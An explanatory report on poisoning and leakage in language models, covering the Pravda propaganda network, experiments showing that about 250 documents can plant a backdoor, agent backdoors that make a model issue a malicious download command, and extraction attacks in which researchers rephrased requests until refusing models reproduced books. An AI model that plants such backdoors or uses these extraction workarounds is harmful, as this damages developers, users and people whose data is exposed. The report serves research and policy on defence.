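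### Attempts outside the laboratory

NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, but it lists three real cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter so that later messages would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify it.

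In all three cases the system kept learning from whatever outsiders sent it, so the attackers needed only an ordinary user's access. A bank that retrained its model every night on new applications would be in a similar position, unlike a bank that trained its model once on old records.

The most discussed recent case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites produce no original content and copy from sources including Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that they published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. But Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports about 6,000 a day that year, later rising to as many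 as 23,000.

Few people seem to read these sites. The Decoder reports that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Such a large output for so few readers suggests, but does not prove, that the intended audience is software. The American Sunlight Project named the tactic "LLM grooming", but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

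### Citing a page and learning from it

A Pravda article could reach a chatbot's users in two ways. If the chatbot can search the web, it may find the article and use it to answer a question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The second way, and the only one that is data poisoning, is for a developer to train a model on the article. Any effect would then remain with the search function switched off.

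Much of the commentary does not distinguish between a chatbot's training data and the material it retrieves when answering a question. In March 2025, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated a Russian disinformation network's false claims in 33% of their answers to questions about 15 false stories. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, although the headline refers to training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots. NewsGuard's test could not establish this because it examined the chatbots' answers, which do not show where a false claim came from.

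Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition of false claims. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the link to support a false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for publishing neither its full set of questions nor its scoring method, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

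These results are good evidence that chatbots sometimes find Pravda pages through search. They also show that linking to Pravda is different from repeating false claims. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

Alyukov and colleagues also argue that the links reflect "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than successful grooming. They reason that successful grooming would have produced links in response to all kinds of questions, but nearly all the links followed questions about obscure claims. This argument is less convincing, because someone trying to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern. The study is also small, with questions only in English and all the answers collected on one day.

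Evidence about training is more indirect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compares FineWeb, a large open collection of crawled text, with a database of state-controlled news outlets. State media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. State propaganda can therefore reach training collections in bulk, especially in languages with little other text online. But these figures cover state media in general, and a newspaper that publishes propaganda for human readers is not deliberately poisoning a model, even if the effect is the same.

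The Pravda network copies claims from other outlets, which makes it even harder to tell whether its pages have influenced a model. A model that repeated one of these claims without search might have learned it from the state broadcaster that published it first. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the Pravda pages and one without, and compare their answers with search turned off. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues did this, so their work doesn't show whether the network has changed any model's weights.

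At least one developer has removed Pravda domains from its training data, along with others under EU sanctions (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). This is a sensible precaution, but domain blocklists have limits. In *SWARM* (2026), trained readers checked 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of recurring Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the supporting documents, because mainstream websites carried the narratives too.

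## How much poison it takes to change a model

Experiments published since 2025 suggest that, for simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison. More complicated behaviour may take many more poisoned documents, and the percentage seems to matter for general damage to a model.

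### Poisoning as two optimisation problems

In mathematical terms, data poisoning is two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The attacker chooses which documents to add, and the developer then trains on the mixture:

- Attacker: choose P, with at most N documents, to make A(ŵ) as large as possible.
- Developer: find ŵ, the value of w that makes L(w; C + P) as small as possible.

C is the clean data, P is the set of poisoned documents, and w is the model's weights. The training loss, L, measures how badly a model with those weights fits the data. Training searches for ŵ, the weights with the lowest loss. A measures the attacker's success, for example as the share of prompts containing the trigger that make the model misbehave. N is the limit on how much poisoned data the attacker can add.

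The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before training and predict how they will affect the model. Solving the attacker's problem exactly would mean training a new model for every possible P, and an outsider doesn't know C anyway. In the experiments below, researchers instead wrote poisoned documents to a recipe and trained models on them. A successful attack therefore shows that a certain amount of poison is enough, but an attacker with a better recipe might need less, or might succeed where these experiments failed.

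The budget can be a number of documents, as above, or a poisoning rate, usually written ε (epsilon), which is the poisoned share of the training data. For a dataset of fixed size, either one determines the other. If the dataset grows and the number of poisoned documents stays at 250, the poisoning rate falls.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the loss the developer minimises as (1 − ε) times the loss on clean data plus ε times the loss on poisoned data, where ε is the poisoning rate. Poisoned documents contribute less to the total as ε shrinks, which is why people expected clean data to dilute poison. But dilution matters only if fitting the poison makes the model fit the clean data worse. If the clean data almost never contains the trigger, the model can learn what to do after the trigger without doing worse elsewhere. This is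 probably why adding clean data does so little against a backdoor.

### The percentage assumption

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch, with 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data to see whether the poison's effects would last.

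Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat confidential text from its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favor certain products or make false claims, such as that California is larger than Texas. All the attacks except the one for harmful requests still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The gibberish attack was the strongest and worked on up to 100% of prompts, so they repeated it with less poison. It still worked when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

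An attacker would need about 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison even 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues consider 0.1% practical because they calculate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a pretraining dataset through Wikipedia alone. But that figure relies on the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia, which a real attacker would probably not reach.

The experiment also could not show whether the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned data or the absolute amount. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, whatever its size, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. The lowest rate that worked was equivalent to 1 million poisoned tokens. That is about 600 documents of 1,680 tokens each, although their documents were probably shorter and more numerous.

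### The 250-document result

To learn whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their percentage of the training data, researchers had to keep one fixed while changing the other. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, using what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments so far. They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; the AI company Anthropic; and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

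The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be roughly the best use of a given amount of computing. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and ran every version three times with different random starting points, making 72 training runs.

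Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally unless a prompt contained the trigger, and then to produce gibberish. To check, they gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is to a language model, so gibberish scores much higher than prose. A value of 100 means, loosely, that the average token had a 1% chance of coming next.

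Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which they judged to be a noticeable decline in the text. None of the models trained on 100 poisoned documents reached that threshold. Models of every size reached it with 250 or 500, and the increase was over 200 by the end of training, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

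The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The last column below shows how many poisoned documents the attacker would have needed for each model if they had to match the share that worked on the smallest.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
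|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

The 250 documents worked even on the largest model, where they should have fallen far short if success depended on the percentage of training data poisoned. This is strong evidence against the old assumption, at least for this backdoor.

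This is weaker evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the smallest model might need 110 documents and the largest 240. But they also tracked the attack during training and found that models of different sizes picked up the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. With 500 documents, the results for all sizes overlapped. The number needed therefore probably grows little, if at all, across these model sizes.

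They found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters from a halfway point. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often. However, each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same batch (the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights). The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

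### Fine-tuning with a few dozen examples

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share. Souly and colleagues tested whether this share matters by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how often the attack succeeded.

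The researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the company's public service. The language-switching backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ninety examples are 9% of the smaller dataset and 0.09% of the larger. If this also holds for the bank's loan records, the bank could not counter a dishonest clerk simply by adding more honest records. But the researchers did not test tables of loans or the human preference data that contractors produce.

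The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the developer's choices. An 80% success rate took only 20 poisoned examples at the highest setting of the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, but 90 at the lowest. Poisoned examples placed at the start of the Llama model's fine-tuning lost most of their effect as clean examples followed, while those spread evenly through the dataset were most effective. An outside contributor usually controls neither the learning rate nor the order of the examples.

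### Limits of the result

A model that produces gibberish after a rare phrase could disrupt a service, but regulators worry more about other attacks. Souly and colleagues chose this one because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into a chatbot. They leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was also much smaller than the biggest commercial models, so applying the result to those means extrapolating.

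The backdoors' success rate also fell slowly when the researchers kept training the language-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The speed of the decline depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier data, in ways they could not explain. A short round of further fine-tuning, which taught the models to answer in English even when the question was in German, was more effective. The success rate dropped almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. This test somewhat favours the defender, because the fine-tuning taught the reverse of the planted behaviour, and a real developer may not know what has been planted. Still, Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic fine-tuning.

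They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger datasets offer more places to insert poison but the attacker doesn't need to insert more. This is plausible, but the 250 documents have to reach the final dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted in web comments has a 0.13% chance of reaching it. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would therefore have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting but would take much more work than posting 250 documents.

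### From planted text to a harmful action

Many companies now use language models as agents that can run commands and edit files, so a poisoned model could do damage directly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poison in the pretraining data could survive all the later stages of building an agent and cause it to take a harmful action.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using fine-tuning on example tasks, training on human preferences for safe answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. All the data after pretraining was clean. The attack succeeded if the agent produced a command to download a program from the attacker's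 web address and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so one planted command could serve many purposes.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, and such a path might already be on the victim's computer. They tested each model 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often the finished agents issued the command, averaged over three training runs.

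| Parameters | Trigger | Prompts with a success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare characters | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare characters | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare characters | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the higher figures, arguing that an agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for an agent in heavy use, but the last column is more relevant to a single encounter. Even there, the largest model issued the command about half the time when it saw a matching file path. It did so just as often for paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so it had learned a pattern rather than just memorising examples.

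Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. On one standard set of trigger-free prompts, the finished agents never issued the command, and on another they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Their scores on ordinary tasks were also close to those of unpoisoned models.

The wording of the poison made a very large difference. The figures in the table come from documents that state the association between trigger and command in passing, as if it were a fact about some computer system. When the researchers used the same amount of poison but wrote it as sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, the largest model's success rate with file paths was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. The plain statements also look more like ordinary technical writing, so they are probably harder to filter out.

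### Whether 250 documents are enough for an agent

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, which their summary underplays. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers, the agents never issued the command. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest model issued it at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare characters. The success rate per try was 0.07%.

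This doesn't contradict the 250-document result, because the two experiments differ in at least two ways. An agent has to produce a working command in many different situations, which is harder than producing gibberish. The backdoor also has to survive fine-tuning, whereas Souly and colleagues measured theirs before fine-tuning. It isn't clear which difference matters more, but 250 documents is not a general figure for how much poison it takes to compromise a model.

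These runs also do not show that the number of documents decides the outcome for agents. With 50,000 documents and the rare characters, the success rate over 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither the number of documents nor the percentage of poison explains this pattern, since the number was the same for all three models and the percentage was highest for the smallest. The most likely explanation is chance. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the largest model on 0.1% poison gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0% with the rare characters.

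The success rate in the main experiment rose steeply with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But their largest model is small by current standards, and every model in that experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment did not test what happens when the dataset grows with the model. They also planted only one fixed command. It remains untested whether poison could teach an agent to write subtly insecure code suited to each project, which would worry the bank's engineers more.

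*SilentCall* (2026), a fine-tuning study, is a better test of whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters for agents. It describes experiments that planted a backdoor to make a model with 4 billion parameters secretly use a software tool. The 161 training runs varied the number of poisoned examples (25 to 3,181) and clean ones (795 to 3,181), and a backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even with the smallest clean set, where 750 would have been 49% of the dataset. Successful installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The success rate showed no steady trend as the percentage of poisoned examples rose.

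This supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the attack needed roughly ten times as many as it took to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages. The test was also narrower, varying the amount of clean data only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold for Souly and colleagues. The clean examples did have one effect, which was to teach the model when not to use the tool, so an attacker who added more poisoned data than clean data would make the backdoor easier to notice.

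### Damage that does depend on the percentage

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything is in a different position from one planting a backdoor. Halder and colleagues measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoning rate rose. They trained poisoned and clean models with the same design and amount of data, used no trigger, and poisoned a larger share of the data than the backdoor studies did. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ (delta), roughly followed a power law:

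Δ ≈ k × εᵃ

Here k is a constant, ε is the poisoning rate and a is an exponent that determines how quickly the damage grows. There is a simple argument that a should be 2. Training on clean data brings the weights to the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss. Poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halving the poisoning rate should then cut the damage to a quarter.

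Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with the model's size and the length of training. They prove that a smooth valley cannot generally produce such exponents, and offer a simplified mathematical model that can. In that simplified model, rare and extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Ignoring extreme values protects against poison but also discards some of that information, and the best compromise depends on how much poison there is.

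The exponent in this simplified model also depends on how much data there is relative to the number of things to learn. If q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer, the exponent is 2 − 2/q when data is abundant and q/(q + 2) when it isn't. With q = 2, for example, the exponents are 1 and 0.5, so cutting the poisoning rate to a hundredth would cut the damage to a hundredth when data is abundant but only to a tenth when it isn't. The step from this model to real language models is a hypothesis, as Halder and colleagues say.

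Clean data dilutes poison meant to cause general damage, though perhaps less than one would expect. The two findings are compatible because clean text counteracts the poison's effect on how a model writes ordinary sentences, but has almost no effect on how it responds to a trigger phrase that the clean text never contains. An attack without a trigger that targets one subject, like the false belief about California and Texas, probably falls somewhere in between, because the clean data will contain some correct statements about that subject. Zhang and colleagues tested that attack only at 0.1%, so it is unclear how the amount of poison it needs grows with the amount of clean data.

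### What this means for a percentage threshold

If a law allowed training data to be less than 0.1% poisoned, a dataset of 260 billion tokens could contain about 155,000 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each. That is about 620 times the 250 documents that the gibberish backdoor needed. A lower limit would help only until datasets grew. A limit of 0.0001% would allow about 155 such documents in that dataset, which is fewer than 250, but about 3,500 in a dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens. The rule would therefore tend to be loosest for the most capable models, which are usually trained on the largest datasets.

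A percentage threshold is also hard to apply to deliberate poisoning. To calculate the percentage, a developer would have to know which documents are poisoned, and could then delete them. A random sample could easily contain none of the poisoned documents. If 250 documents out of 155 million were poisoned, an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing even one.

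Legislators might instead limit the share of data from unverified sources, which a developer could at least measure. But a 1% limit would still allow about 1.5 million documents from such sources in the 260 billion tokens. It might reduce the number of people able to insert poison, but it would not keep the amount of poison below what is needed to create a backdoor.

Replacing the percentage with a fixed number would fit the evidence on backdoors better, but there is no single number to choose. In the experiments, some backdoors needed a few dozen examples and others about a thousand, depending on the behaviour, the wording and the developer's settings. Repeated documents also complicate the count. The Olmo 3 developers repeat their best web pages up to seven times, so 36 poisoned pages could appear about 250 times in training, and it isn't clear whether repeated copies work as well as different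 documents. A safer rule would require developers to remove any document they know to be poisoned, however small its share.

Percentages are still useful for measuring ordinary data quality. If clerks mislabel loans at random, a bank could estimate the share of wrong labels from a sample. But a low error rate is not evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor.

Finally, a limit on poisoned data would not catch model poisoning, in which somebody changes the model itself. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, and confirmed the effect with 1,025 such facts. The model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. The 1.1% is a share of weights, not training data, so it can't be compared with a data poisoning rate. But the risk is real in medicine, where researchers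 often build on models that others have trained and shared, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out.

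## Model leakage and its connection to poisoning

"Model leakage" can mean either that training data comes out through a model (data leakage) or that somebody steals or copies the model itself (model theft). *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) separates attacks the same way, by whether the attacker wants the training data or the model's design and weights.

Regulators who list leakage beside poisoning mostly mean the leakage of data, not the theft of a model. The EDPS contrasts poisoning with the exposure of individuals' data, and the US Food and Drug Administration lists data leakage and model stealing as separate threats to medical devices. The "confidentiality attacks" in the EU AI Act could be either. Data leakage from the bank's model would harm the borrowers in its records, whereas model theft mainly harms whoever paid to build the model. Poisoning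 is more closely connected to data leakage, because poisoned examples can make a model reveal other people's records.

### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights store that data in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that data. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) points out that users can extract only what a model has memorised, but the model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

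To extract a text, an attacker typically sends the model the text's opening words, sees how it continues, and concludes that the continuation was in the training data if it is long and exact enough. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training data, sends the first 50, and checks whether the model returns the other 50 word for word. A match of that length, about 37 words, is very unlikely to be a coincidence, whereas a five-word match could easily be a common phrase. The prompt must not include the expected continuation, because the model could then copy it from the prompt.

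This test suits a researcher who already has the text. Someone trying to learn a borrower's account number has nothing to compare the output with, and a model can invent a plausible number. But some secrets can be checked in other ways. Credit card numbers, for example, contain a digit calculated from the others, which exposes many wrong guesses.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early studies extracted hundreds of exact passages from language models, including rare and sensitive ones, and that later work found that larger models memorise more, as do models that see a text more often in training. In 2023, researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT 3.5 by asking it to repeat a single word forever. The longest exact passage they obtained was slightly over 4,000 characters.

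### Extraction from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues extracted much more text from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, told it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent altered versions of the instruction until one worked. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. The table gives their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

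| Model | Share of book extracted | Altered requests needed | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 0 | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 0 | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 821 | $1.37 |

The results show that the companies' safeguards did not reliably prevent extraction. They cannot be used to rank the models, because each figure comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. None of the four models could continue the control text, a novel published in July 2025, after they had all finished training. This makes it hard to explain the other results as good guessing.

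The study is less alarming for the bank's borrowers than the table suggests. Most of the experiments extracted no more than 10% of a book, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that another model was known to have memorised heavily. A famous novel may also appear many times in web data, while a borrower's repayment history may appear once. The study shows that commercial models can leak long passages, but it does not measure how often they leak personal records. It also does not cover the newer models released since.

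The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuning made commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper objects that this figure counts any match of five or more words. The researchers prompted the models with detailed plot summaries, which can contain the book's own phrases, and generated 100 versions of every excerpt. A book of 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 outputs, roughly 100 times as much text as the book, so some short matches would occur by chance. The paper has no control to show how many.

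Cooper also helped write the study of the four commercial models and has a stake in how the field measures memorisation, but the objection seems right, though it does not refute the whole paper. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, of several hundred words, are real extraction, and thinks it plausible that fine-tuning can expose much memorised text. Prospective plaintiffs have already asked Cooper about using the paper in copyright cases. A regulator who required leakage tests would face the same problem, and would need to set a minimum match length and insist on a control.

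### Membership inference and model inversion

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. They send the record to the model and, if the model is unusually confident in the correct answer, conclude that the record was probably in the training data. To judge what is unusual, they can train models of their own, some with the record and some without. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a bank trained a model only on people who had defaulted, anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was in the training data would learn that the neighbour had defaulted.

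A common measure of success is the membership advantage:

Advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly identifies as training records. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack gives 1.

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 borrowers whose records were in the bank's training data and 1,000 whose records were not. If the attacker correctly identifies 500 of the first group as being in the data and wrongly identifies 240 of the second, the advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is 0.50 − 0.24 = 0.26. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) reports these rates for an existing attack on a model trained to recognise small photographs. Poisoning the training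 data reduced the false-positive rate to 0.05% at the same true-positive rate, which raised the advantage to 0.4995.

The advantage has not quite doubled, which understates the change. In the first case, 500 of the 740 people the attacker names, or 68%, were in the data. In the second, the attacker would wrongly name one in every 2,000 outsiders, so almost every accusation would be correct. An attack with a tiny advantage can also be serious. If it identified 1% of the borrowers and never made a mistake, its advantage would be only 0.01, but those ten people would have lost their privacy completely. Tramèr and colleagues therefore concentrate on how many members an attack finds when it makes very few false accusations.

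In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to infer what its training data looks like. The attacker sends many slightly different inputs, sees which changes make the model more confident, and concludes that the input with the highest confidence resembles the training data. With a face-recognition model, for example, the attacker might build up a picture of someone from their name. In a related attack, attribute inference, the attacker infers one missing detail. Someone who knew everything about a borrower except her income could try each income band and see which best fitted her known outcome.

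These conclusions are less certain than those drawn from an exact quotation. The reconstructed face may be a blend of several photographs. The income may be right only because people in her job usually earn that much, in which case the model would have given the same answer without her record. That inference may still harm her, but it would not be a leak of training data.

### Stealing or copying a model

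Model weights are files that an insider or intruder can copy. The thief can then run the model without the developer's filters and try to extract training data as often as they like. Stealing the weights removes some of the obstacles to extraction, but it does not directly expose the training data, because a model does not usually store records separately.

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. They send the model many questions and train their own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

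Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as programming and the use of software tools. In some, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which would make useful training data.

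The total averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, few enough that one account might not stand out. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from repetitive prompts and coordinated timing across accounts, and linked them to the laboratories through internet addresses and other technical records. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

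Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic competes with the three accused companies and uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Anthropic accuses them of taking the model's skills in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It does not allege that anyone took the weights or obtained other customers' data.

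Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation, but it does not explain how they will work. If the company altered answers so that a copied model learned the wrong things, it would be poisoning the copier's training data in self-defence. This could also harm an honest customer who trained a model on those answers.

### How poisoning makes a model leak

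Tramèr and colleagues start from an old rule in computer security, that there is no privacy without integrity. They ask whether someone who can add records to a training set can use those additions to learn about the existing records.

The simplest case is a model that judges each loan applicant by a majority vote of the three most similar past borrowers. Suppose an attacker knows a borrower's details, including that she repaid, and wants to find out whether the bank trained on her record. The attacker adds three records to the training data: two copies of hers, one marked "repaid" and one marked "defaulted", and an almost identical record marked "defaulted". The attacker then queries the model with her details. If her real record is in the data, it and the two copies are the closest matches, and the vote is two to one for "repaid". If it isn't, the three added records are the closest matches,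 and the vote is two to one for "defaulted". This single query reveals whether her record was used, provided no other record in the data is as similar to hers.

The effect on neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, is less exact but works on the same principle. Tramèr and colleagues added copies of a photograph with the wrong label to the training data. A model trained on these copies tends to mislabel the photograph, but less often if the correctly labelled original is also in the data, which makes the original's presence easier to detect. With eight such copies, about 0.03% of the training set, the attack identified 59% of the targeted photographs that were in the data, compared with 7% without poisoning. In both cases, it wrongly identified only 0.1% of the photographs that were not in the data as being there.

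Poisoning had the largest effect on the photographs that had been safest. For the 5% that were hardest to identify, poisoning with four copies of each raised the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 43%. A borrower with an entirely ordinary record therefore can't assume that it will protect her privacy. However, the attacker needs to know the target record, or one very like it, before training begins.

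An attacker who controls more of the training data does not need to target a particular record. In one experiment, one of two parties contributed half the training set and gave all its photographs the same label, which made it easier to tell which of the other party's photographs were in the data. At a true-positive rate of 50%, the false-positive rate fell from 24% to 3%. This is a problem for banks that train a shared model without showing one another their records, because encryption can hide a bank's data from the others but cannot stop a dishonest bank from contributing harmful data. If five banks contributed equally, each would control a fifth of the data rather than half, so the effect might be weaker.

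Language models can leak whole secrets in this way. In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) planted harmless-looking sentences that led up to an invented number, picking them at random from a machine-written set. They then fine-tuned the model on company emails to which they had added a secret 12-digit number. The model saw this number at most twice, and the planted sentences had no overlap with it. The researchers could extract the complete number about 10% of the time after about 50 poisoned sentences, but never without poisoning. The poisoned sentences had taught the model to memorise numbers of this sort.

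The success rate rose further when the attacker knew roughly what kind of text would come before the secret, such as a short biography, and imitated it. Larger models also leaked more, at least up to 6.9 billion parameters, the largest size the researchers tested. In the main experiments, however, the researchers assumed that the attacker could try to extract the secret after every training step. A real attacker would probably have to wait for the finished model, which might no longer leak the secret.

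Panda and colleagues also found that the effect could survive thousands of training steps when the poison was in the pretraining data and the secret appeared only in the fine-tuning data. The two datasets can therefore belong to different organisations. An attacker could plant text on the web, a developer could pretrain a model on it, and the bank could later fine-tune that model on confidential loan files that the attacker has never seen. The resulting model could be more likely to reveal those files even if the bank had secured them perfectly.

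*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies a model that a company fine-tunes on contributions from its users, one of whom is an attacker trying to recover questions the others submitted. The researchers mixed 50 poisoned examples with about 5,000 honest mathematics examples, then asked the fine-tuned model for questions on various topics. In one model, the share of honest questions it reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%, or from about 120 questions to about 450. The best filter the researchers tried missed most of the poisoned examples.

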